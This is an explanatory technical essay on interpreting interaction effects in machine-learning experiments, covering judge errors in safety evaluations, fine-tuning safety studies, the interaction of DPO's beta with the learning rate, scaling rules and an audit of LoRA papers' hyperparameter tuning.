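Loftus (1978) illustrated this problem in *On interpretation of interactions* with a hypothetical memory experiment in which recall falls faster under one condition than under another. He drew four possible curves relating the quality of stored information to the probability of recall, all of which fitted the same recall data. Under two of the curves, the information also decayed faster in the first condition. Under another it decayed equally fast in both, and under the last it decayed more slowly in the first. Recall data alone therefore could not show which condition, if either, caused faster forgetting.

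*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) calls an interaction removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes the effects add up. A crossover, where one factor's effect changes direction depending on the other factor, is not removable. In one variant of the invented table of learning rates and KL penalties, raising the learning rate took harmful answers from 4% to 6% under the strong penalty and from 5% to 3% under the weak one. Any order-preserving rescaling f keeps f(6) above f(4) and f(3) below f(5), so the learning rate's effect stays positive under the strong penalty and negative under the weak one. The effects would add up only if these two were equal.

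Loftus's test requires plotting the data twice, once with each factor on the horizontal axis, because the crossover may be visible for only one of them. The main effects provide another check, because a factor's effect changes sign only if half the difference of differences is larger than its main effect. An interaction is therefore always removable if this quantity is smaller than both main effects. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extend the warning to main effects, concluding that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable.

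By this test, rescaling can remove even the 23-point interaction in the original table, since half of 23 is less than either main effect. If the four rates of 4%, 5%, 6% and 30% become 0, 1, 2 and 3, raising the learning rate adds 2 under either penalty. But on that scale the jump from 6% to 30% is no bigger than the step from 5% to 6%, which no developer would accept. In ratios, the high learning rate multiplies harmful answers by 1.5 under the strong penalty and by 6 under the weak one, and the interaction is also large in log-odds. Whether an interaction survives on the scales people have reason to use matters more than whether some scale would remove it.

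Loftus also based his argument on the premise that the probability of a response matters only as a sign of something in the mind. This holds only partly in safety research, where the rate of harmful answers also matters in itself. Over a million harmful requests, going from 2% to 4% means 20,000 more harmful answers, and going from 20% to 40% means 200,000 more. A company deciding which model to release should care about this 18-point interaction. However, the 18 points are weak evidence for a claim about mechanism, such as that large models lose their refusals more easily.

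Crossovers may be rare among published interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classified them, partly by eye. Four were crossovers, 20 were removable by rescaling the measure, and 42 were borderline cases, in which one factor seemed to have no effect at one level of the other. The borderline interactions would survive rescaling if that effect were exactly zero, but a non-significant result does not show that it is. One-factor-at-a-time (OFAT) studies are most likely to miss a setting that does nothing at the baseline but has a large effect elsewhere, and this pattern belongs to the borderline group.

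### Rates near 0% and 100%

Safety-trained models often refuse nearly every harmful request on a test, so their attack success rate (ASR) is close to zero. If a safeguard cuts one model's ASR from 40% to 20%, it can cut another model's ASR of 3% by at most 3 points. The resulting interaction of at least 17 points is not evidence that the safeguard works less well in the second model.

A floor can also hide an interaction. Suppose a test has 200 harmful requests, and a higher learning rate raises the true rate of harmful answers from 0.05% to 0.5%. About a third of the time, the researchers would see no harmful answers at either learning rate and conclude that the learning rate has no effect. If the same change had little effect with a different data mix, they would also miss the interaction between learning rate and data mix. A very strong attack causes the same problem at the top of the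 scale, because every model then answers almost every request.

Log-odds do not solve this, since the log-odds of zero are undefined. Analysts usually add a small constant to each count, but the result then depends on the constant. If one model gives 0 harmful answers out of 200 and another gives 4 out of 200, adding 0.5 to the counts gives an odds ratio of about 9, and adding 0.1 gives about 42. Using harder requests or a larger test set helps more than changing the scale.

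### When the judge's errors differ between cells

If a judge flags a share a of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share b of the harmless ones, then

judged rate = b + (a − b) × true rate

This rearranges the equation in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). When a and b are the same in every cell, every difference in percentage points is multiplied by a − b. With a at 90% and b at 10%, an 18-point interaction becomes 14.4 points, and a true interaction of zero stays zero. Ratios are less robust. The same judge would turn a doubling from 2% to 4% into a 14% increase (11.6% to 13.2%), and a doubling from 20% to 40% into a 62% increase (26% to 42%).

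Judge errors are more serious when their rates vary between cells. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 5% in all four cells, and the judge catches 90% of them in every cell. It wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers in three cells but 40% in the fourth, where training has garbled the answers. The judged rates are then 6.4% in three cells and 42.5% in the fourth, an apparent interaction of about 36 points that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

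Fiedler found errors of this kind on exam questions with known answers. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, were almost equally accurate in mathematics, and Gemma was 4.8 points better in biology. One judge's labels put Gemma 4.6 points behind in mathematics and 12.7 points behind in biology. Relative to Qwen, Gemma therefore did 4.5 points better in biology than in mathematics, but the judge's labels showed it doing 8.1 points worse. A second judge made nearly the same error. In safety testing, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with human labels and found that their accuracy depended on which model had written the answer and which attack had prompted it.

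### A fine-tuning study in which the judge failed

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that seemingly trivial changes in setup shift safety scores. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* with one of the more thorough experiments on how harmless fine-tuning affects safety. They fine-tuned four models (Llama with 1 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen with 4 and 8 billion) on five datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics), Science10k (science questions with written reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage).

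All the runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed. For each model and dataset, the team used four LoRA settings, combining two sizes of the added set with two choices of which layers to adapt. Each run lasted five epochs, and the team tested the model after every epoch on 1,840 unsafe questions from four benchmarks. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to label answers as harmful or not.

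Harmfulness generally rose over the first two epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the training task kept improving. By the fifth epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen was safer, and only the smaller Llama was more harmful on average. A study that stopped after one epoch could easily have reported lasting damage in models that would have recovered with more training.

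The dataset appeared to interact strongly with the model. The team's most accurate version of the smaller Qwen gave harmful answers to 8.5% of the safety questions after training on GSM8K and to 48.7% after training on ARC. For the larger Llama, the figures were 6.9% and 6.5%. Switching from GSM8K to ARC seemed to raise the rate by about 40 percentage points in the Qwen model and lower it by 0.4 in the Llama model. This is technically a crossover interaction, which no change of scale would remove.

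But when Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the answers, they found that models trained on ARC and BoolQ had often learned to reply with a single letter or word, even to safety questions. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe. For example, it classified "FALSE" as a harmful reply to a user who asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder. For the smaller Qwen, judged harmfulness rose with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a reference model, used here as a sign of incoherence. The training had damaged the models' ability to write sentences, and Llama Guard scored this as a loss of safety. The researchers read the answers qualitatively and did not calculate corrected rates, so some of the 40 points may be real.

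Even when the answers were coherent, the conclusions depended on the measure and the benchmark. For the models trained on Alpaca, the team added a second evaluator, which checks whether an answer complies with the request. Compliance was generally more common than harmfulness, since a model can respond to a dangerous question without giving dangerous help. In the smaller Llama, harmfulness often fell over the five epochs while compliance rose. After training on GSM8K, the larger Llama was much safer than the original model on one set of questions, SORRY-Bench, but less safe on another, BeaverTails-Intent.

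These problems affected the assessment of SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve safety during fine-tuning. SafeLoRA compares a model's weights before and after its original safety training and uses the difference to define directions associated with safety. When a LoRA update points too far from those directions, SafeLoRA projects it back onto them. The team reported the most accurate version and the least harmful version for each model and dataset.

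| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Qwen, ARC | 27.0% | 48.7% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| Smaller Qwen, GSM8K | 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| Larger Qwen, Science10k | 6.8% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 6.6% |
| Larger Llama, Science10k | 5.1% | 3.6% | 6.7% | 3.3% |

SafeLoRA's most striking result, a 43-point drop for the smaller Qwen on ARC, is also its least trustworthy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that SafeLoRA reduced incoherence on ARC and BoolQ, so part of the drop may have come from the model writing coherently again rather than refusing again. SafeLoRA's safety advantage over ordinary LoRA also depends on how the versions are chosen. Its least harmful version was safer than an ordinary version chosen for accuracy in 15 of the 16 pairs of models and datasets. When both are chosen for accuracy,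 SafeLoRA is safer in 11, and two of the comparisons differ by 0.03 points or less.

Some interaction between SafeLoRA and the model or dataset may still remain. On Science10k, SafeLoRA made the larger Qwen less accurate and more harmful, while on GSM8K it improved the smaller Qwen on both measures. The study cannot establish the cause, though. It used one learning rate throughout and sometimes reduced the batch size to fit in memory, so a difference between models could reflect how well those settings suited each one. The spread it reports is across LoRA settings, not repeated seeds.

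### False findings among many tests

An experiment with five factors has ten pairwise interactions. If none of them is real and the tests are independent, testing each at the usual 5% level gives a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false finding. Including interactions of three or more factors raises the number of tests to 26 and the chance to 74%. Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA*, found that recent articles in six leading psychology journals almost never corrected for this.

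The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten interactions, each must pass at the 0.5% level. This keeps the overall chance of a false finding at or below 5% but makes real interactions harder to detect. The correction works only if researchers count every interaction they examined, including those they dismissed after a glance at a plot.

A common mistake is to infer an interaction because one effect is statistically significant and another is not. This produces false interactions even when researchers don't search for them. Suppose a method reduces harmful answers by 5 points in one model and 3 in another, each with a standard error of 2. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the difference between the two is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, well within the range of chance. These results therefore don't show that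 the method works only in the first model. The statistics blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the likely reasons why so many underpowered interaction studies appear to succeed.

### How much data an interaction needs

The statistician Andrew Gelman argues that researchers usually have far too little data to study interactions. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), he considers a balanced experiment with N observations and noise of standard deviation σ. A main effect compares one half of the data with the other and has a standard error of 2σ/√N. An interaction is a difference between two differences, each comparing two quarters of the data, and has a standard error of 4σ/√N. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, its signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter as large. Because the standard error falls with the square root of the sample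 size, matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times the data.

In such a case, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. When the interaction reaches significance, its estimated size is on average more than three times the true value. The stricter threshold for ten tests lowers the chance of detecting it to about 2%. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* includes a table of sample sizes for medical trials, in which detecting an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations takes 664 patients and detecting one a quarter of that size takes 10,624, or 16 times as many.

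The factor of 16 also holds under the usual ±1 coding of factorial designs, even though the main effect and the interaction then have the same standard error. Gelman's follow-up, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction, explained* (2023), shows why. Switching to ±1 coding halves the main effect and its standard error, and quarters the interaction and its standard error. Both standard errors become σ/√N, but an interaction that was half the main effect is now a quarter of it. For example, if the effects in two groups are 15 and 25, the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. In ±1 coding, the coefficients are 10 and 2.5. The main effect's signal-to-noise ratio is still four times the interaction's, so the interaction still needs 16 times the sample size.

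The disagreement is about how large interactions usually are. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from the MRC CBU brain-research unit in Cambridge, finds equal power for main effects and interactions in simulated two-by-two experiments. It assumes their coefficients are equal, which means one factor has no effect at one level of the second factor and twice its average effect at the other. Gelman agrees that detecting the interaction takes no extra data in this case. But if the factor's effects at the two levels are 10 and 30, detecting the interaction takes four times as much data as detecting the main effect.

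The interactions that mislead OFAT studies most are about as large as a main effect or larger in ±1 coding, so the factor of 16 applies least to them. In the original invented table, detecting the interaction takes only about 1.4 times as much data as detecting the learning rate's main effect. A small factorial experiment will rarely settle modest interactions, such as one method helping somewhat more in one model than in another.

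The absolute size still matters because variation between seeds can hide a small interaction. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs that differ only in their seed, one run per cell gives the interaction a standard error of 4 points, enough to hide the 4-point crossover. Detecting the crossover with 80% probability takes about eight runs per cell, or 32 in all. More test questions cannot replace those runs, because they only measure the same trained models more precisely.

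### What to ask of a reported interaction

A useful report gives the rates in all four cells, so that readers can calculate the interaction on the scale that suits the claim. Percentage points suit a claim about how many harmful answers users will receive. If the claim is that one setting changes how another works inside the model, the interaction should also appear in log-odds or be a crossover, and no rate should be close to 0% or 100%.

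The next check is whether people have labelled a sample of answers from every cell. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates, with confidence intervals, and how much its overall reliability differs between the models under comparison. Labels for one model's answers cannot safely be used to correct another model's score. When Fiedler tried such a correction in biology, the estimate of Gemma's deficit grew from 12.7 to 33 points, although Gemma was in fact ahead. Even without formal labelling, reading a few dozen answers from the most extreme cell would reveal a model that replies in single letters.

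Readers also need to know how many interactions the researchers examined and how many separately trained models each cell contains. The confidence interval should be for the interaction itself, since intervals for the separate effects do not measure the interaction's uncertainty. An interaction that researchers predicted in advance and then found again in newly trained models deserves far more trust than the largest of ten interactions from a single experiment.

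## Interactions that follow from the training equations

Researchers can predict some interactions before training a model. If two settings are multiplied together in the weight update equation, the effect of one will usually depend on the value of the other. One example in safety training is direct preference optimization (DPO), where β and the learning rate appear in the same term.

### How β enters the DPO update

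In a DPO training pair for a harmful prompt, the preferred answer would be a refusal. The margin Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer:

Δ = log [p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred)] − log [p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)]

Here p is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, p_ref is the reference model's probability, and the logarithms are natural. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the margin as a change in relative odds. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the odds of the refusal relative to the harmful answer quadruple, and Δ is log 4, or about 1.39. The two models are identical when training starts, so Δ starts at zero.

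The loss for one example is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, not a standard deviation. The derivative of log σ(z) is σ(−z), and the chain rule brings out a factor of β:

d/dΔ [−log σ(βΔ)] = −βσ(−βΔ)

β now appears twice. Inside σ, it sets how quickly the gradient fades as the margin grows. A large β makes it fade early and leaves the model close to the reference, which is why people interpret β as the strength of the KL constraint. Outside σ, β multiplies the whole gradient. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, argues that earlier work had not isolated this outer factor.

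Plain gradient descent moves the weights by the learning rate, η, times the gradient. For a single example, one step changes the margin by approximately

ηβσ(−βΔ)g²

where g is the size of the margin's own gradient with respect to the weights. At the start σ(0) is ½, so the first step is proportional to ηβ. Halving β slows early training exactly as halving the learning rate would. Lowering β therefore weakens the KL constraint and slows training at the same time.

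Taking logs does not remove the interaction between η and β, because β also appears inside σ. If β appeared only in the product ηβ, the two effects would add on a log scale, since log(ηβ) = log η + log β.

### Where training stops

In Kruzhilov's model, training on an example effectively ends when the size of the gradient falls below a tolerance, τ. This single number stands for the noise in the updates, the decay of the learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives 1 + e^(βΔ) = β/τ, and solving for the margin gives

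Δ* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

The gradient is largest at the start of training, when its size is β/2. If β is 2τ or less, the gradient starts at or below the tolerance and training never starts. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, increasing β at first increases the final margin, because the gradient stays above the tolerance for longer. As β increases further, the gradient's earlier fading outweighs this effect and the margin shrinks. The margin peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ, where the derivative of Δ* is zero.

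With τ = 6×10⁻⁴, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012 and the peak is near 0.0028. Three values of β show the pattern:

- At β = 0.001, the starting gradient is 0.0005, below the tolerance of 0.0006, so the model does not move.
- At β = 0.002, Δ* = 500 × log(2.33), or about 424.
- At β = 0.01, Δ* = 100 × log(15.67), or about 275.

Cutting β from 0.01 to 0.002 moves the model further from the reference, as the usual interpretation of β suggests, but cutting it again to 0.001 stops the model from moving at all.

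The learning rate enters through τ, which Kruzhilov derives as ε/(ηg²), where ε is the smallest change in the margin per step that stands out from the noise. If ε and g stay the same, doubling the learning rate halves τ and shifts the whole curve:

| β | Δ* at the original learning rate | Δ* at twice the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 (dead zone) | 847 |
| 0.0015 | 270 | 924 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 867 |
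| 0.01 | 275 | 348 |

Lowering β from 0.002 to 0.0015 reduces the margin at the original learning rate and increases it at the higher one, which is a crossover interaction. This prediction depends on ε staying fixed. Noise in the updates also grows with the learning rate, and if ε grew in proportion, τ would not change and the crossover would disappear.

### The β sweep

Kruzhilov tested the theory on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using 36,299 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. The runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 24. The main comparison covered four values of β with five seeds each, and a denser sweep covered 14 values with one to five seeds each. To estimate the KL divergence, Kruzhilov sampled answers to 256 validation prompts and compared their probabilities under the trained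 and reference models.

| β | KL per token | Mean margin measured | Δ* from the formula, τ = 6×10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 424 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 461 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 275 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 105 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 |

The KL divergence was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. The standard deviation across seeds was about 0.01 at each value, so chance cannot explain the gap. The runs at 0.0005 and 0.001 moved less than the run at 0.002, though they would have moved furthest if β controlled only the constraint. The size of the first gradients was also proportional to β to within about 2% across a 20-fold range, which directly confirms the outer factor.

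Support for the stopping formula is weaker. Kruzhilov estimated τ from this same sweep, getting 5.99×10⁻⁴ from the position of the peak and 6.37×10⁻⁴ from the shape of the curve, so the agreement on the peak's position is not an independent test. Near the peak, the measured margins are roughly a third of the predicted ones, because the formula gives a ceiling for a single pair of answers. Training also still changed the model in the dead zone, where the KL was 0.35 at β = 0.001. The formula is more accurate on relative sizes. It predicts that the margin at β = 0.002 will be 1.5 times the margin at β = 0.01, and the measured ratio was 1.6.

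How far a model moves from the reference model also doesn't show whether it has become safer or less safe. Kruzhilov tested some of the trained models on instruction following, but not on harmful requests.

### AdamW and retuning

Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW instead of SGD. These optimizers divide each update by a running average of the gradient's size. The outer β scales both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. A small constant in the denominator, 10⁻⁸ by default, keeps the cancellation from being exact, but it matters only when β is tiny. In two of Kruzhilov's AdamW runs, this constant would halve the first updates at a β of about 10⁻⁵ in one run and 7×10⁻⁷ in the other. DPO studies usually use values between 0.01 and 0.2, so a team training with AdamW is unlikely to land in the dead zone.

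The learning rate can still interact with β under AdamW, because AdamW does not remove the β inside σ. While βΔ is small, σ(−βΔ) is close to ½ for any β. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers σ(−βΔ) from 0.49 to 0.38 at a margin of 5, and from 0.38 to 0.007 at a margin of 50. A low learning rate or a short run keeps the margins small and can make β look unimportant. The invented table of learning rates and KL penalties had the same pattern. AdamW probably reduces this difference between small and large margins, since its rescaling offsets part of any decline in σ(−βΔ) that all the examples share.

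Under SGD, a developer can compensate for a lower β by raising the learning rate so that ηβ stays the same. Kruzhilov tried this on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, pairing β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 10⁻³ and β = 0.02 with half that rate. From the first epoch on, the two validation losses, averaged over four seeds, differed by at most about 0.005. Yet after six epochs the KL per token was 0.81 with β = 0.01 and 0.28 with β = 0.02. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the length-adjusted win rates were 48.6% with β = 0.01 and 62.4% with β = 0.02.

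Retuning had equalised the early speed of training but not its endpoint. The difference was not visible in the losses because they depend only on the product βΔ, so a margin of 100 with β = 0.01 gives the same loss as a margin of 50 with β = 0.02. The losses matched less closely on HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset, where they differed by up to 0.03.

Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant. This leaves the optimum unchanged but removes the outer factor of β from the gradient, which becomes −σ(−βΔ). Under the same stopping rule, the final margin then falls steadily as β rises, without a dead zone or a peak. Under SGD, sweeping β with the new loss at a fixed learning rate is equivalent to sweeping β with the standard loss while holding ηβ fixed. How strongly two settings interact can therefore depend on how the developer defines them. With matched learning rates, eight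 pairs of runs showed no significant difference in performance, so the change is not in itself a better training method.

### What a β sweep measures

Under SGD, a β sweep at one learning rate therefore changes both the KL constraint and the training speed, and the results cannot separate their effects. Under AdamW, β's effect on speed largely cancels at ordinary values of β, but the best β may still be best only at that learning rate.

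In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) swept β from 0.1 down to 0.005 on two 7-billion-parameter models, using one training recipe. The Mistral model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 14.0 at β = 0.1 to 16.3 at 0.01, then fell to 12.4 at 0.005. The Tulu model did best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005. Liu and colleagues interpret β as the strength of the KL constraint. Their measurements support this over the range they tested, since smaller values changed the probabilities of more tokens by large amounts, with no sign of a range where lowering β had no effect. But the sweep cannot show whether 0.01 would still be best for Mistral at a different learning rate, or whether a lower learning rate would have kept Tulu from degenerating.

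Tuning the learning rate and β one after the other only partly solves the problem. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) sweeps the learning rate at β = 0.2, then sweeps β at the best learning rate. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes the opposite order, testing seven values of β at a learning rate of 6×10⁻⁷ and then four other learning rates with the two best β values. Either search can discard a value that would have worked well with a different value of the other setting.

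*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) uses a safer design. In its main sweeps, it tests several learning rates at each β, keeps the best, and plots answer quality against measured KL divergence. Choosing the best learning rate at each β treats it as a nuisance hyperparameter. Measuring KL shows how far each model moved, so the comparison does not rely on β as a stand-in.

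Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran grids of learning rates and β values on five sizes of Qwen3. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win an estimated 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. The worst combinations left the model worse than when it started. This range makes tuning important, but it could come from main effects as well as from an interaction.

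The grids are also relevant to Kruzhilov's warning about the loss. The combination with the lowest validation loss scored, on average, 62% of the way from best to worst on chat benchmarks. Comparing losses across values of β cannot fully explain this, because the loss was also an unreliable guide to the learning rate when Mahadik and colleagues held β fixed.

### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate, η, also interacts with the batch size, B. Averaging B gradients leaves noise with a variance proportional to 1/B. Training on a fixed number of examples, N, takes N/B updates. Under SGD, the total movement along the true gradient is proportional to ηN/B, and the accumulated noise has a variance proportional to η² × (1/B) × (N/B), or N(η/B)². Both stay the same if the learning rate rises in proportion to the batch size.

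Adam needs a different rule because it divides by the gradient's typical size, which is proportional to 1/√B when noise dominates the gradient. The noise in each update then doesn't depend on the batch size, and its accumulated variance is proportional to η²N/B. To keep this variance constant, the learning rate must rise with the square root of B, an argument that *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also recounts. Quadrupling the batch size therefore requires four times the learning rate under SGD and twice the learning rate under Adam.

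An ablation that compares batch sizes of 16 and 64 at a single learning rate is likely to favour whichever size that rate suits. The same problem can arise unintentionally, as when Vishnubhotla and colleagues reduced the batch size to save memory. By the square-root rule, halving the batch size has roughly the same effect as raising the learning rate by 40%.

Theorists have derived both rules, but under assumptions that real training meets only loosely. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) obtains the linear rule for SGD and cites theoretical support for the square root with adaptive methods at a fixed token budget. Measurements are less tidy:

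- *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) reports an exponent of 0.62 ± 0.05, where the square root would be 0.5.
- *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that going from a batch size of 1 to 1,024 in a model with 30 million weights called for about 3 times the learning rate, not the 32 times that the square-root rule gives. That is an exponent of about 0.16.

One reason for the spread is that the best learning rate levels off once batches are large enough for noise to matter little. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the square root as a local approximation. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) cites work in which the best learning rate for Adam-style updates rises and then falls as batches grow. The equations show that learning rate and batch size interact, but any particular exponent is a rule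 of thumb. These measurements come from pretraining, not safety training.

### Learning rate and model width

The width of a neural network, n, is the number of units in each hidden layer. Each update changes the network's output through all these units, so the same learning rate can have a larger effect in a wider model. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) quantifies this effect for linear networks. To first order, one step of gradient descent changes the output by the learning rate, η, times a sum over layers. Each layer's term is the squared length of the signal reaching it multiplied by the squared length of the gradient coming back to it.

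Under the standard parametrization, the squared length of the signal grows in proportion to the width n, while the squared length of the gradient stays roughly constant. The output therefore changes about n times as much per unit of learning rate, and the best learning rate shrinks towards zero as the network widens. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, introduced by Yang and Hu, prevents this by scaling the initial weights and the learning rate with width. In Hayou's setting, μP only has to reduce the variance of the initial output weights from 1/n to 1/n². This cancels the factor of n, and Hayou proves that the best learning rate then converges to a positive constant. For Adam, μP also divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width.

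The proof covers linear networks trained by gradient descent from random weights. For real language models, *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) calls learning rate transfer "ultimately a heuristic without guarantees". *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that transfer works mainly early in training. Safety training is even further from the proof's assumptions, because it starts from pretrained weights and the models in a family usually differ in depth as well as width. Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes. A study that applies one learning rate to a small and a large model may therefore attribute a difference in tuning to size.

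### Learning rate and curvature

Many other factors may interact with the learning rate because they change the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. For a loss of ½λθ² with a single weight θ, the gradient is λθ, and one step of gradient descent gives

θ_new = (1 − ηλ)θ

The weight converges to the minimum only if the learning rate η is below 2/λ, where λ is the curvature of the loss, and it gets there in one step if η = 1/λ. With many weights, the curvature differs by direction, and η must be below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest curvature.

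That limit is a mathematical result for quadratic losses, but the claim that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to λ_max is a rule of thumb. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) say in *Learning Rate Matters* that the relationship typically holds, and they found a general negative correlation between the two across LoRA variants.

The rule is harder to apply to neural networks because their curvature responds to the learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that λ_max rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there, while the loss keeps falling over longer periods. Developers therefore cannot measure the curvature once and calculate the best learning rate from it. In one example, training took 3,700 steps with a learning rate small enough to keep λ_max below 2/η, and 1,000 steps with a larger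 one. For Adam with its usual settings, the limit is about 38/η on a rescaled measure of curvature, but *Taming Curvature* (2026) notes that researchers had verified this theory only in models with up to about 25 million weights.

In DPO, β also affects the curvature of the loss. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is β²σ(βΔ)σ(−βΔ), which equals β²/4 at the start of training. Raising β tenfold multiplies this part of the initial curvature by 100. Under SGD, a learning rate that barely moves the model at a small β may therefore be unstable at a large one.

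## How many published studies vary factors together

The training equations predict that the learning rate interacts with several other settings, but no published audit appears to have counted how many papers on RLHF, refusal training or unlearning test the combinations of settings needed to detect these interactions. The closest count covers papers on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which many safety studies use for fine-tuning, but those papers measure capability, such as accuracy in mathematics or coding, and not safety.

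### An audit of 64 papers on LoRA variants

In LoRA, a setting called the rank determines how many weights the method adds. Researchers have proposed dozens of LoRA variants, usually reporting that their variant beats plain LoRA. Lee and colleagues collected 64 such papers: 54 from major conferences and journals, six preprints with more than 40 citations each, and four recent preprints. To be included, a paper had to aim at more effective fine-tuning and use plain LoRA as a baseline.

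For each paper, they checked whether its researchers had varied the learning rate, the batch size and the rank. The learning rate or batch size counted as tuned only if the researchers had tried at least three values on the plain LoRA baseline. For rank, the paper had to compare its new method with plain LoRA at two or more ranks.

By this standard, 46 of the 64 papers left the baseline's learning rate untuned, and only one paper varied all three settings. Adding up the paper-by-paper list gives the full breakdown:

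| Settings varied on the plain LoRA baseline | Papers |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 18 |
| Rank only | 28 |
| Learning rate only | 5 |
| Learning rate and rank | 11 |
| Learning rate and batch size | 1 |
| All three | 1 |

At most 13 papers (20%) therefore varied two of these settings together. The true number may be lower, because a paper that swept the learning rate at one rank and then the rank at one learning rate gets the same entry as one that ran every combination.

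The choice of method is also a factor, though, and 40 papers compared the variant with plain LoRA at several ranks, which makes each a small factorial experiment on method and rank. In 28 of them, the researchers did not tune the baseline's learning rate, so they checked whether the variant's advantage depended on rank but not whether it depended on the learning rate.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some papers were hard to classify because researchers sometimes described their settings incompletely or added tuning experiments after publication. Many of the papers that did tune reported only the best score, so readers cannot tell whether the search range included the best value for each method.

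### Re-testing nine variants

A paper's conclusion can be right even if its baseline was untuned. Lee and colleagues re-tested nine LoRA variants against plain LoRA to find out how much tuning mattered. Five of them (PiSSA, MiLoRA, OLoRA, Init[AB] and LoRA-GA) change the starting values of the added weights. DoRA, GraLoRA and RandLoRA change how the added weights modify the model, and LoFT changes the optimizer.

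The team trained all ten methods on mathematics, using a Qwen model with 600 million weights. They varied the learning rate over three orders of magnitude and averaged three runs at each value. With each method at its own best learning rate, the ten scores fell within 0.84 percentage points. But PiSSA's best learning rate was a tenth of plain LoRA's, and the lowest among the ten methods was about an eighteenth of plain LoRA's.

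The team then compared plain LoRA with four of the variants on a Gemma model with 1 billion weights and on Llama models with 7 and 13 billion. At the main rank, the gaps between tuned methods were at most 1.81 points. The Gemma results in mathematics, at a batch size of 64, show how an untuned comparison could have gone wrong:

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
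| 2×10⁻⁵ | 9.12% | 13.67% | +4.55 |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 17.54% | 20.68% | +3.14 |
| 3.6×10⁻⁴ | 19.73% | 20.59% | +0.86 |
| 6.3×10⁻⁴ | 20.46% | 19.11% | −1.35 |
| 1.1×10⁻³ | 19.83% | 15.53% | −4.30 |

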